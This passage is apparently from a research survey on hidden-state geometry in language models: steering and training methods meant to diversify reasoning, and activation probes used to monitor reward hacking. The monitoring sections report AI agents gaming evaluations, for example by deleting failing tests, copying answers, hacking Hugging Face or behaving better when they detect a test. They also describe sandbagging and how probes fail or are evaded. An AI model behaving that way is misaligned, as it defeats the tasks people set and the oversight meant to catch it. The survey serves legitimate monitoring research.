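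Different people also name variables and lay out code differently, and an imperfect embedding may count some of that as diversity. The labels provide a check. For 274 problems whose two reference solutions use different paradigms, Jangra and Muresan measured how often ten solutions matched the labels of both. Gemma-4-31B did so for 28% of the problems with ordinary sampling, and for 61% when each prompt asked for something different from its earlier solutions. Other human solutions matched both for 70%. On this measure, the model with those prompts came fairly close to human variety in paradigms but remained far behind in data structures (23% against 80%).

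A small comparison with execution traces shows how much text embeddings miss. It uses Python programs that produce the same result. In 6 pairs the programs look different but behave alike, such as recursive and iterative versions of one search. In 17 pairs they work differently, such as quick sort and bubble sort. A good measure should give the pairs that behave alike a much higher similarity:

| Measure | Same behaviour | Different behaviour | Gap |
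|---|---|---|---|
| Code embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Code embeddings after training on labelled pairs | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| BehaveSim, which compares execution traces | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

BehaveSim runs both programs and matches up their intermediate states, so it compares what the programs compute rather than how they are written. Its developers wrote the test pairs, so the test may favour it. The method works only for problems whose intermediate states are comparable.

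## Pushing hidden states apart on purpose

Most of the studies so far measured spread that was already there. If spread leads a model to use different approaches, pushing its hidden states apart should increase the number of approaches across its solutions. Researchers have tried this by steering a model while it writes and by rewarding spread during training.

### How SPREAD steers solutions apart

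Khanh and colleagues call their steering method SPREAD. The model writes N solutions to one problem in parallel. After 100 tokens, the software reads the newest token's hidden state in each solution, h₁ to h_N, and looks for steering vectors v₁ to v_N that make the volume of the states as large as possible. It then adds vᵢ to the hidden state of every later token in solution i. It computes new vectors at tokens 600, 1,100 and 1,600.

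If V is the matrix of steering vectors, the software maximises the volume score of the steered states:

log det(I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), with ‖vᵢ‖² ≤ αᵢ and αᵢ = C‖hᵢ‖ / p

Here p is the number of dimensions, and Khanh and colleagues set C to 1 or 10. Without a limit, lengthening the vectors would keep raising the score, and a large push could erase information the model needs. The researchers proved that the best vectors are always as long as the limit allows, so the software aims for pushes of that length even when the solutions already differ. It improves one vector at a time over 20 rounds. In a speed test with 32 solutions and 16,384 dimensions, this took less than 1.8 seconds.

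The limit makes the pushes very small. Both tested models have 1,536 dimensions, so for a hidden state of length 100, the steering vector is √(100/1,536), or 0.26, long when C is 1 and 0.81 long when C is 10. If two such states have a cosine of 0.9, the best pushes lower it to about 0.898 when C is 1 and 0.894 when C is 10.

Khanh and colleagues themselves concede that this "does not necessarily lead to diversity in the reasoning paths".

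### What a push at the last layer can change

In the main experiments, SPREAD adds the steering vector to the output of layer 28, the last layer of both models. There is no later layer to use the steered state, and the computation for later tokens doesn't use it either, because attention in each layer works from the output of the layer before it. The vector can therefore affect the rest of the solution only by changing which token the software picks.

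A token's logit depends on the dot product of its output vector with the hidden state. Adding v raises the logits of tokens whose output vectors point the same way as v and lowers others. Since v stays the same for up to 500 tokens, SPREAD in effect gives each solution a slight, fixed preference for certain words. This preference depends on the hidden states at a single token, so SPREAD can push two solutions further apart just because they differ in pace or in their next word.

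When the steered and unsteered models read the same text, their hidden states before the last layer's output are identical. SPREAD therefore can't change the mechanism by which the model processes a given text. It can still change the approach, because one word can commit a solution to using coordinates instead of classical geometry. But any method that changes words could do the same, including slightly raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

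Khanh and colleagues compare SPREAD only with unsteered sampling, but they also needed to compare it with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Even a meaningless push will occasionally change a token, after which the rest of the solution can be completely different. Steered and unsteered runs are therefore effectively different random draws, and Khanh and colleagues used only one random seed.

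They also steered each of the 28 layers in turn, and a push at an early layer can change later computation. But they tested this only on the 30 AIME24 problems, and they measured whether any of eight solutions was correct, not how many approaches the solutions took.

### Results on three benchmarks

Khanh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version trained for mathematics at five temperatures. GPT-4.1-mini counted the unique solutions to each problem. Averaging their results over the temperatures gives:

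| Benchmark and model | At least one correct: plain, C = 1, C = 10 | Unique solutions: plain, C = 1, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24, base | 4.0%, 7.3%, 6.0% | 4.56, 6.27, 6.18 |
| AIME24, mathematics | 19.3%, 24.7%, 23.3% | 4.47, 6.33, 6.39 |
| MATH500, base | 51.1%, 52.4%, 52.6% | 2.87, 2.86, 2.88 |
| MATH500, mathematics | 84.2%, 84.3%, 84.3% | 1.83, 1.81, 1.83 |
| OlympiadBench, base | 26.3%, 26.8%, 26.4% | 5.54, 5.53, 5.55 |
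| OlympiadBench, mathematics | 50.2%, 50.4%, 49.9% | 4.13, 4.13, 4.12 |

SPREAD seems to help a lot on AIME24 and hardly at all on the other two benchmarks, which have 500 and 675 problems. Even at individual temperatures, the counts on the larger benchmarks never differ by more than 0.12. On AIME24, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so the average accuracy gains equal half a problem to two problems.

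The higher counts on AIME24 come from odd results for plain sampling. As the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the base model's counts are 6.67, 3.60, 3.37, 6.17 and 2.97. Lower temperatures normally make solutions more alike, as on OlympiadBench, where the count falls steadily from 6.14 to 4.69. The mathematics model's counts on AIME24 also jump, from about 3.5 at the three higher temperatures to 6.17 and 5.53 at the lower two.

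All six low counts are below 4, which would make sense if the judge had received only four solutions in those runs instead of eight. Khanh and colleagues do not discuss the jumps. In the four runs with higher counts, plain sampling averages 6.1 unique solutions, compared with 6.3 for SPREAD with C = 1 and 6.1 with C = 10, so almost none of the advantage remains.

The count also measures differences in approach only loosely. Under the judge's instructions, solutions count as different if their steps or structure differ, even if they use the same method. The count also includes wrong solutions, and the base model solved at most 10% of the AIME24 problems, so nearly all the variety on that benchmark is among failed attempts.

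In an appendix, the researchers tested the link between volume and variety more directly. They generated 16 steered solutions for each question and drew ten random subsets of eight. Subsets with a larger volume had more unique solutions, even among subsets for the same question. When the volume score, summed over the anchor points, was higher by 1, the odds that a solution was unique were about 2.4 times as high (p = 0.001).

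This is evidence of a correlation, but solution length could produce it. Longer solutions reach more anchor points, so they contribute to the total more often. They may also contain more steps for the judge to tell apart. The regression doesn't adjust for length or correctness.

If a larger volume caused the variety, SPREAD should visibly increase the number of unique solutions. For eight states of length 100 with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair, and with C = 1, the best pushes raise the volume score by about 0.12 at each anchor point, or 0.48 over all four. According to the regression, that should raise a count of 4.0 unique solutions to about 4.8. The mathematics model's count on OlympiadBench stayed at 4.13. The lengths and cosines in the actual models may differ, but the comparison suggests that the correlation between volume and variety has another cause.

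### Rewarding effective rank

Unlike steering, training changes the model's weights, so it can change the computation in every layer. A common form of RLVR called GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and computes each solution's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group average. Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

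In *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Huang and colleagues present VERL, a method that adjusts the advantage according to the effective rank of the response's hidden states, which it tracks as the response grows. Velocity is how fast the effective rank changes, and acceleration is how fast the velocity changes. If the effective rank is 4, 7 and 9 at three successive points, the velocity is 3 and then 2, and the acceleration is −1. VERL also smooths these differences. Huang and colleagues use effective rank as a measure of exploration, the search for new ideas, and velocity as a measure of exploitation, the use of ideas that work. Acceleration determines how strongly training encourages each.

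They found that a high effective rank or velocity sometimes accompanies errors, while acceleration consistently separates correct responses from incorrect ones. VERL raised accuracy for several models. The largest gain in a series of comparisons was 21.4 points, on questions from the 2024 Gaokao, China's university entrance examination.

VERL measures effective rank within a single response. Eight copies of one wide-ranging solution would score as highly as eight that take different approaches, so the reward does not directly encourage a model to vary its approach between attempts. A response's hidden states can also span more directions because the response discusses more topics, checks its result or strays off topic.

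The effective rank of a whole dataset also rises with validation scores during training, but any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if neither influences the other. The evidence given for exploration is higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which measures success, not variety.

### Rewarding spectral dispersion

*ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a different kind of spread, based on how hidden states change from token to token. A small trained layer first compresses each last-layer hidden state to 50 numbers between 0 and 1. The method then finds the matrix K that best predicts each token's 50 numbers from the previous token's. The eigenvalues of K describe patterns in this sequence. A pattern whose eigenvalue has magnitude 0.9 shrinks by a tenth with each token, and one with magnitude 1 keeps its size.

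Their measure, dynamic spectral dispersion, is the variance of these magnitudes. Four magnitudes of 0.9 give a dispersion of 0, while magnitudes of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.1. Zhang and colleagues interpret high dispersion as a sign of flexible computation. Like VERL, ReLaX scores each response separately, so its reward doesn't require two solutions to differ.

Very high dispersion is unlikely to reflect flexible reasoning. ReLaX applies an extra penalty when a response's dispersion exceeds 10, and without this penalty the dispersion grew until training collapsed. Since eigenvalue magnitudes can't be negative, their variance can exceed 10 only if at least one of them is above 6.3. A pattern with that eigenvalue would grow more than sixfold with each token, which numbers that must stay between 0 and 1 can't do for long. Such an eigenvalue probably comes from a direction that the states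 barely use or from a poor fit.

ReLaX raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 26.0% with GRPO to 31.6% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 27.1% to 32.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. The gains were larger for 7B models (34.8% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5-7B), but the GRPO figures for that size come from SimpleRL, a separately published set of models, so differences in training data may account for part of the gains.

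Several of Zhang and colleagues' own results count against a simple link between dispersion and good reasoning:

- Individual solutions with higher dispersion were not much more likely to be correct.
- Rewarding entropy, the unpredictability of the next token, also raised dispersion in a model that handles images and text, but it hurt performance.
- Rewarding dispersion in all responses, instead of only those with a positive advantage, made a model worse than it had been before training.
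- A weight of 0.1 on the reward worked best, 0.3 barely improved on GRPO, and 1.0 did harm.

Zhang and colleagues give a few examples but did not count strategies. In one example, two models both answered a problem correctly. The ReLaX model checked its answer with the law of cosines, while a model trained to have higher entropy wrote Python code that it had no means of running. The models differed in how they checked their answers, but this doesn't show that ReLaX found more ways to solve the problem.

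### Pulling correct solutions together

If spreading hidden states improved accuracy by multiplying strategies, pulling them together might be expected to do harm. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, found that it can help. Their method, Hidden-Align, acts on the last-layer hidden state at the token just before the model begins its final boxed answer. At that point, correct solutions to one problem have an average cosine of about 0.84, compared with about 0.4 during the reasoning. Hidden-Align adds a small penalty to the training loss:

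0.001 × (1 − mean cosine between correct solutions)

The penalty applies to the last layer, but training with it changes the weights of every layer. It can therefore change how the model computes, unlike a vector that SPREAD adds at the same layer. Compared with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, Hidden-Align raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 37.4% to 41.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0% to 58.2% for the 4B model and from 60.3% to 65.7% for the 14B model.

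Wang and colleagues also tried other pushes at the same token, including ones that spread the states apart. On four of the benchmarks, the 4B model scored:

| Added to training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.7% |
| Pull correct solutions together | 49.7% |
| Push all solutions apart | 45.3% |
| Push incorrect solutions apart | 44.4% |
| Pull all solutions together | 42.6% |
| Pull correct solutions together and push all apart | 39.9% |

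Pushing all solutions apart scored higher than the baseline, but so did pulling them all together. Pulling correct solutions together also helped, but combining this with pushing all solutions apart scored lower than the baseline. These results are hard to explain if accuracy depends on spread in any simple way.

Chance may explain some of these gains. Wang and colleagues tested 18 alternatives to their chosen setting, varying the loss, position, layer and weight, and 13 beat the baseline, including one with a penalty ten times weaker. The baseline run may therefore have scored low by chance, and they do not report how much accuracy varies between repeated runs. They also selected the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. The gain from pulling correct solutions together is more convincing because it is larger and appears at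 three model sizes.

But this gain does not show that fewer approaches are better. Wang and colleagues did not count approaches, and they argue that their penalty leaves the earlier reasoning free to vary. At the token they chose, the model is about to write the same marker and then the same answer in every solution, so even solutions that take completely different approaches could have almost identical hidden states there.

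### Counting strategies among correct solutions

In *The Illusion of Diversity* (November 2026), Fu, Lin and colleagues went further by counting strategies separately from accuracy. They argue that rewarding variety in everything a model writes mostly produces varied mistakes. In one of their comparison runs, entropy rose sharply late in training while accuracy levelled off or fell.

They therefore define effective entropy, which includes only correct solutions:

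effective entropy = −Σ r(o) π(o) log π(o)

The sum covers every possible solution o. π(o) is the probability that the model writes it, and r(o) is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Their training method, VEPO, adds effective entropy to the GRPO objective. This makes correct solutions more likely, with a stronger push for those the model is currently unlikely to write. VEPO works with probabilities and does not use the geometry of hidden states.

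Effective entropy can rise without any new strategy. Fu and colleagues show that it equals Z·H − Z log Z, where Z is the total probability of a correct solution and H is the entropy among the correct ones. If all correct texts are equally likely, the formula gives:

| Case | Chance of a correct solution | Number of correct texts | Effective entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 1,000 | 3.80 |
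| Higher accuracy, same texts | 80% | 1,000 | 5.70 |
| Same accuracy, ten wordings of each text | 50% | 10,000 | 4.95 |

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes accuracy with variety, so they counted strategies separately. They used the 441 MATH500 problems that a GRPO model and a VEPO model, both with 7 billion parameters, had each solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. They compared eight correct solutions from each model, averaging over 10,000 random draws, so that higher accuracy could not inflate the strategy count.

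A separate text model embedded the solutions without their final answers, and an algorithm clustered those that lay close together. The researchers set the cutoff for closeness using labels from two mathematicians, who marked 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones without knowing which model wrote them. The mathematicians agreed well (kappa 0.82). On pairs held back for testing, the clustering had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84.

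VEPO's solutions formed 2.68 clusters per problem, compared with 2.31 for GRPO, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). Using another embedding model reduced the difference only to 0.31, and matching solutions by length reduced it only to 0.34. About 93% of the correct answers from both models had sound reasoning, so VEPO's extra clusters do not come from reaching right answers through faulty reasoning more often.

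This is much better evidence than a rise in accuracy, but clustering errors could still explain the difference. If recall is the share of same-strategy pairs that the algorithm keeps together, the algorithm wrongly splits 16% of those pairs. Eight solutions that use one strategy form 28 pairs, so it would split about 4.5 of them. Separating one solution from the other seven splits 7 pairs, so these errors amount to roughly 0.64 false clusters per problem. If recall were only 0.75 for VEPO's solutions, there would be 1.0 false clusters per problem, and the increase of 0.36 would be almost as large as the measured gain.

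This difference in recall is plausible because VEPO favours improbable texts, and unusual wording makes a text improbable. Fu and colleagues could rule it out by reporting the clustering's error rates separately for each model. The confidence interval accounts for variation between problems but not between training runs. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so VEPO may only have slowed the loss of approaches that Lee and colleagues found after other kinds of training.

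### Why accuracy does not count strategies

For VERL, ReLaX and Hidden-Align, the main evidence of success is accuracy, either on one attempt or over several. Pass@k may look like a measure of variety because it gives a model several chances to find a method that works. But if a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Raising the chance that a single attempt is correct from 10% to 15% raises pass@8 from 57% to 73%, even if every attempt takes the same approach and the model has only become more careful with its arithmetic. Hidden-Align pulls hidden states together, yet on one AIME problem that Wang and colleagues examined, training with it increased the number of correct solutions from 11 to 26 out of 32. The chance that four solutions drawn at random from the 32 include a correct one therefore rose from 83% to almost 100%.

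The number of strategies can also increase with almost no change in pass@k. Fu and colleagues counted 16% more strategy clusters on MATH500 after VEPO than after GRPO, but pass@32 was 92.6% for VEPO and 92.4% for GRPO. In Yang and colleagues' study of competition problems, all four models reached high accuracy, but each produced fewer valid strategies than a reference collection of human solutions contained, especially in geometry and number theory. More attempts produced more strategies, but with diminishing returns.

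When accuracy improves after training that spreads hidden states, several explanations compete with the idea that the model has learned more strategies.

**Training may stall later.** In the ReLaX experiments, a model trained with ordinary GRPO lost entropy rapidly within the first 50 steps, and then its progress stalled. A reward for spread could slow this loss and let the model keep learning, even if it learns only to carry out its usual method more reliably.

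**Answers may get longer.** Models trained with ReLaX wrote longer responses than those trained with GRPO. The extra length gives the ReLaX models more room to check their work or finish a long calculation.

**Correct solutions may receive more weight.** ReLaX rewards dispersion only in responses with a positive advantage, so its bonus may also make the model learn more from successful attempts. Fu and colleagues tested this explanation for VEPO with a version that reinforces all correct solutions equally, however probable they are. For the 7B model, average accuracy was 58.9% with GRPO, 59.9% with this version and 61.1% with VEPO. Nearly half of VEPO's gain therefore required no preference for unusual solutions, compared with a little over a third for the 1.5B model.

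**The gain may partly be luck.** Accuracy can easily move by a few points, as SPREAD's results on 30 problems and Hidden-Align's many variants both show. Repeated training runs help test for this, and VEPO improved average accuracy over GRPO in all three pairs of runs at each model size. But they can't show which of the other explanations is right.

Wang and colleagues have already trained two models that would allow a better test, one with a loss that pushes the hidden states of all solutions apart and one with the opposite loss. Researchers could take eight correct solutions to each problem from both models, match them for length, and have people sort them by approach without knowing which model wrote them. If spreading hidden states creates new approaches, the first model should use more approaches than the second, regardless of which is more accurate. Because the losses act just before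 the final answer, researchers would also need to check that the losses changed the spread earlier in the solution, where the model chooses its approach.

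## Reading hidden states to oversee and evaluate models

Monitoring a model is less demanding than steering it, because a monitor only has to recognise a strategy that people want to know about, while steering has to produce a new one. Much of the recent work concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs) may pass by deleting the test that its program fails instead of repairing the program. The files it leaves behind often show which method it used.

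### Goodfire's monitor

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites this incident and argues that milder cases are routine. Goodfire ran three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory against instructions, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. An agent can recognise an evaluation and still do the task honestly, so a stricter definition might give lower rates.

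Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples to find a signal of reward hacking. They took the difference between two average hidden states as their direction w, as is common in steering. They then used the dot product w·h to score any hidden state h while the agent was working.

The researchers checked what the direction means by finding the internet texts that activate it most. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in general. Another describes a program that hid information in its street maps so that it could later turn them back into aerial photographs. Neither text is code, so the direction responds to more than the surface features of the synthetic examples.

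But the model isn't cheating when it reads either text. An agent that considers a shortcut and rejects it might also activate the direction, so a high score is a reason to inspect what the agent did.

Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacking effectively, generalize well beyond their training data, and catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's chain of thought.

### Detection on labelled runs

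In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured detection using 173,561 runs of Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with prompts that encouraged shortcuts. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs from the final files and test results, and a simple rule labelled the rest. In an audit of 305 runs, human reviewers assisted by a language model agreed with 97% of the labels.

A run counted as a shortcut even if the cheating failed. For example, an agent might delete one failing test but still fail another. If only successful cheating counted, the probe would learn to classify this run as honest.

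One of the probes scores every token using hidden states from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious lines can raise the score before the agent has finished writing. For the final verdict, the researchers combined this probe with others and with 22 simple features of the files.

They tested the combination on 315 new problems, comparing runs only with other runs on the same problem, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on. The average AUROC was 0.997, and monitoring took 8 milliseconds.

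The hidden states account for only part of this figure. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of shortcuts involved changing them, which software can detect by comparing files. GPT-5.4 also had access to some of the file features when it assigned the labels, so the features and labels are not fully independent.

The LessWrong post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still add little. Its author planted a loophole that rewarded Qwen2.5-0.5B for copying a wrong answer from the prompt. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but simply checking whether the model's answer matched the one in the prompt caught every case. The author then changed the grader to require worked steps, hoping for a better-disguised hack, but the model solved the problems without using the loophole. The experiment used one small model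 and a toy task, but it is a good reason to compare any probe with the simplest check of the output.

The source of the labels also matters. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained one version of each of three models on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They labelled each hidden state by the version that produced it. Both versions answered the same prompts, so topic can't explain the separation between their hidden states, but the two kinds of training may also have produced different writing styles, which could contribute to it.

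Wilhelm and colleagues then tested their monitor on model versions trained on data containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. Using GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the reference, the monitor had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 is high only if most alarms are right and the monitor catches most hacks.

### A labelled direction and unlabelled spread

These monitors all learn from contrasting examples, which determine what their scores mean, whereas measures of spread don't use such examples. Suppose honest runs centre on (0, 0) and the first coordinate measures movement towards cheating. Runs at (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the centre, but their cheating scores are 3, −3 and 0. Only the first resembles cheating, and the third might just use another programming language.

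A labelled direction can miss kinds of cheating that the examples didn't include. If the run at (0, 3) cheated in a new way, its score would still be 0, but it would stand out because it is far from the centre. Unlabelled spread can therefore help people choose which runs to inspect, but they still have to find out how those runs differ.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 1% are bad. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. The share depends heavily on how common bad runs are:

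| Share of runs that are bad | Alarms that are right, 5% false-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

At the rates of hacking that Goodfire measured, nearly every alarm would be correct. But when Jiang, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a neutral prompt, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. Their AUROC of 0.997 could mean that 0.3% of honest runs scored above every run with a shortcut and the rest scored below. In that case, if a threshold caught every shortcut at the 0.9% rate, about a quarter of its alarms would still be false.

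Cheating rates also vary between models and situations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. A rate measured in an obvious test may therefore underestimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

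*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* limits a probe to false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary chats, then measures how many deceptive responses the probe still catches.

Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. Reviewers who read the 585 flagged runs would find 90 of the 100 bad ones without reading the other 9,415. Automatically stopping every flagged run would interrupt 495 good ones.

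### Turning activations into text

Reviewers would learn more from a description of a hidden state than from a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write a short description of a hidden state and another to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The rebuilt states eventually accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

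This training doesn't directly reward true statements, so the researchers checked the descriptions by other methods. Several of their cases come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

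The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that result instead of the tool's. The researchers then traced which internal features had influenced the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This tracing, guided by the descriptions, provided the evidence about the mechanism.

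An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that faulty training data was the cause, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change behaviour. In a toy task, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and they could not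 reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They also say the method cannot currently reveal the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it uses.

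Combining many descriptions can increase false positives. To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, the researchers examined descriptions of 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated awareness. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned being in a test.

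### Predicting whether an answer is right

Some researchers use the movement of hidden states to predict whether a solution is correct. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, use labelled solutions to find eight directions in which the movement of correct and incorrect solutions differs most. Within those directions, they measure the net displacement per token and the average curvature of the path. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B include a comparison with an ordinary probe:

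| Benchmark | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, displacement and curvature | Wrong solutions accepted when 95% of correct ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.81 | 65% |
| MATH | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% |
| GPQA | 0.76 | 0.83 | 64% |
| TheoremQA | 0.84 | 0.87 | 76% |
| Social IQa | 0.71 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Fables | 0.72 | 0.72 | 82% |

The movement adds almost nothing to the ordinary probe on three of the six benchmarks. It would also be a poor filter, because a threshold that keeps nearly all the correct solutions also keeps most of the wrong ones.

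Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that correct solutions have more displacement and less curvature. Their curvature formula depends on scale, although they describe it as independent of scale. Doubling all the hidden states doubles the displacement and halves the curvature, because a larger circle bends less sharply. Larger steps could therefore produce both differences even if the shape of the path stayed the same. Displacement per token also tends to fall as solutions get longer, a problem that also affects Vilas and colleagues' scores.

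Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, controlled for length more directly. They measured the average change in hidden states from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that alter the states most. In reasoning models, correct solutions tended to show larger changes, especially in mathematics and science, but the difference was much weaker in subjects such as history and law. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the measure predicted correctness even among solutions of similar length, though token count alone was a competitive predictor overall.

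This can be consistent with Vilas and colleagues' finding that correct answers have shorter total paths. For example, a solution with half as many steps, each 20% longer, has a total path 60% as long.

In *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a language model labelled each step of a solution as set-up, calculation, checking or final answer. Failed solutions returned to calculation after a checking step less often than correct ones, by 5.9 percentage points. Failed solutions of 100 steps or more typically reached a first answer early and then kept returning to it. These findings come from labels of the text and don't depend on measuring hidden states.

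Even a perfect predictor of correctness would reveal little about strategy. Suppose a model writes 100 algebraic solutions, of which 80 are right, and 100 geometric ones, of which 40 are right. Learning that a solution is right raises the chance that it is algebraic only from 50% to 67%. If both strategies succeeded equally often, correctness would give no information about which one the model used.

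### Testing a signal before relying on it

A test of strategy should start with several known strategies for the same problem. Jiang, Li and colleagues did this for cheating by comparing honest runs with shortcuts on one problem at a time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes the labels more reliable by planting loopholes whose use software can detect. For mathematical approaches, researchers could use the pairs of correct solutions that Lee and colleagues' annotators judged.

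The score should stay about the same when someone rewords a solution or adds a redundant check, but change when someone replaces the solution with one of the same length that takes a different approach. The post *Sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations* tests whether probes that detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, still work on reworded prompts. The probes were 85% to 90% accurate on these prompts for three models. False-alarm rates ranged from 3.1% to 25%, and two of the probes had trouble with prompts that merely contained the word "sandbag".

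A simple text classifier should be run on the same tests. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared methods for analysing chains of thought on nine tasks, using data unlike the methods' training data. Probes often did better than a language model acting as monitor, but so did a classifier based on word frequencies. If word counts work as well as hidden states, there is little reason to use hidden states.

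New problems from the same benchmark are a weaker test than a new kind of task. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses a more demanding test, training probes on synthetic data and evaluating them on varied real data. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. A test also needs enough honest examples, because a monitor that raises no false alarms in 300 independent honest runs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

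Comparisons with random directions test whether the signal affects behaviour. *Probing is not enough* argues that reports on safety probes mostly leave out this test. It cites a direction that detected awareness of evaluations with an AUROC of about 0.83, but steering along it recovered less than 5% of the behaviour. A monitor can work even if the direction it reads doesn't cause the behaviour, but that direction may stop predicting the behaviour when the task or model changes.

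Researchers should therefore repeat the tests after further training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, using a compressed description of how the model's hidden states change over time. Reinforcement learning later made reward hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor still detected it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only later training of one model, and the sandbagging probes failed when their author applied them to other models.

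Training a model on the signal itself is riskier, because the model can learn to avoid detection without stopping the behaviour. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor used this way may stop detecting later hacks.

### Unusual methods, numbers of approaches and varied checkers

Geometric spread has three possible uses in oversight and evaluation, and each needs its own version of these tests.

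A monitor could flag solutions that use an unusual method by comparing their hidden states with those of ordinary solutions to the same problem. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a related attempt to detect anomalies in Mistral 7B after fine-tuning it on 12 "quirky" datasets. Methods based on activations were the most accurate, but achieving high accuracy on all the datasets was difficult. To test such a monitor, researchers could mix a few solutions that use a rare approach into many that use the usual one, and make some of the usual solutions oddly worded or unusually long. If the monitor gives those equally high anomaly scores, it is detecting unusual writing. The rare solutions should also stand out more along the monitor's chosen directions than along random ones with similar variance. Reviewers would still have to judge each flagged method, since an unusual proof may be sound.

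To test whether clustering hidden states correctly counts the approaches a model can use, researchers could start with problems where people have found one, two or three approaches among a fixed number of correct solutions. They would set the clustering threshold on some problems and test it on others, including problems from another field. Adding a paraphrase of every solution should leave the count unchanged. If eight solutions form two clusters but the same eight with their paraphrases form four, the method is counting wordings. People also need to label a new sample after training, as shown by the model that learned to satisfy its training judge while using fewer approaches. Counts from before and after training are comparable only if the clustering makes similar errors on both.

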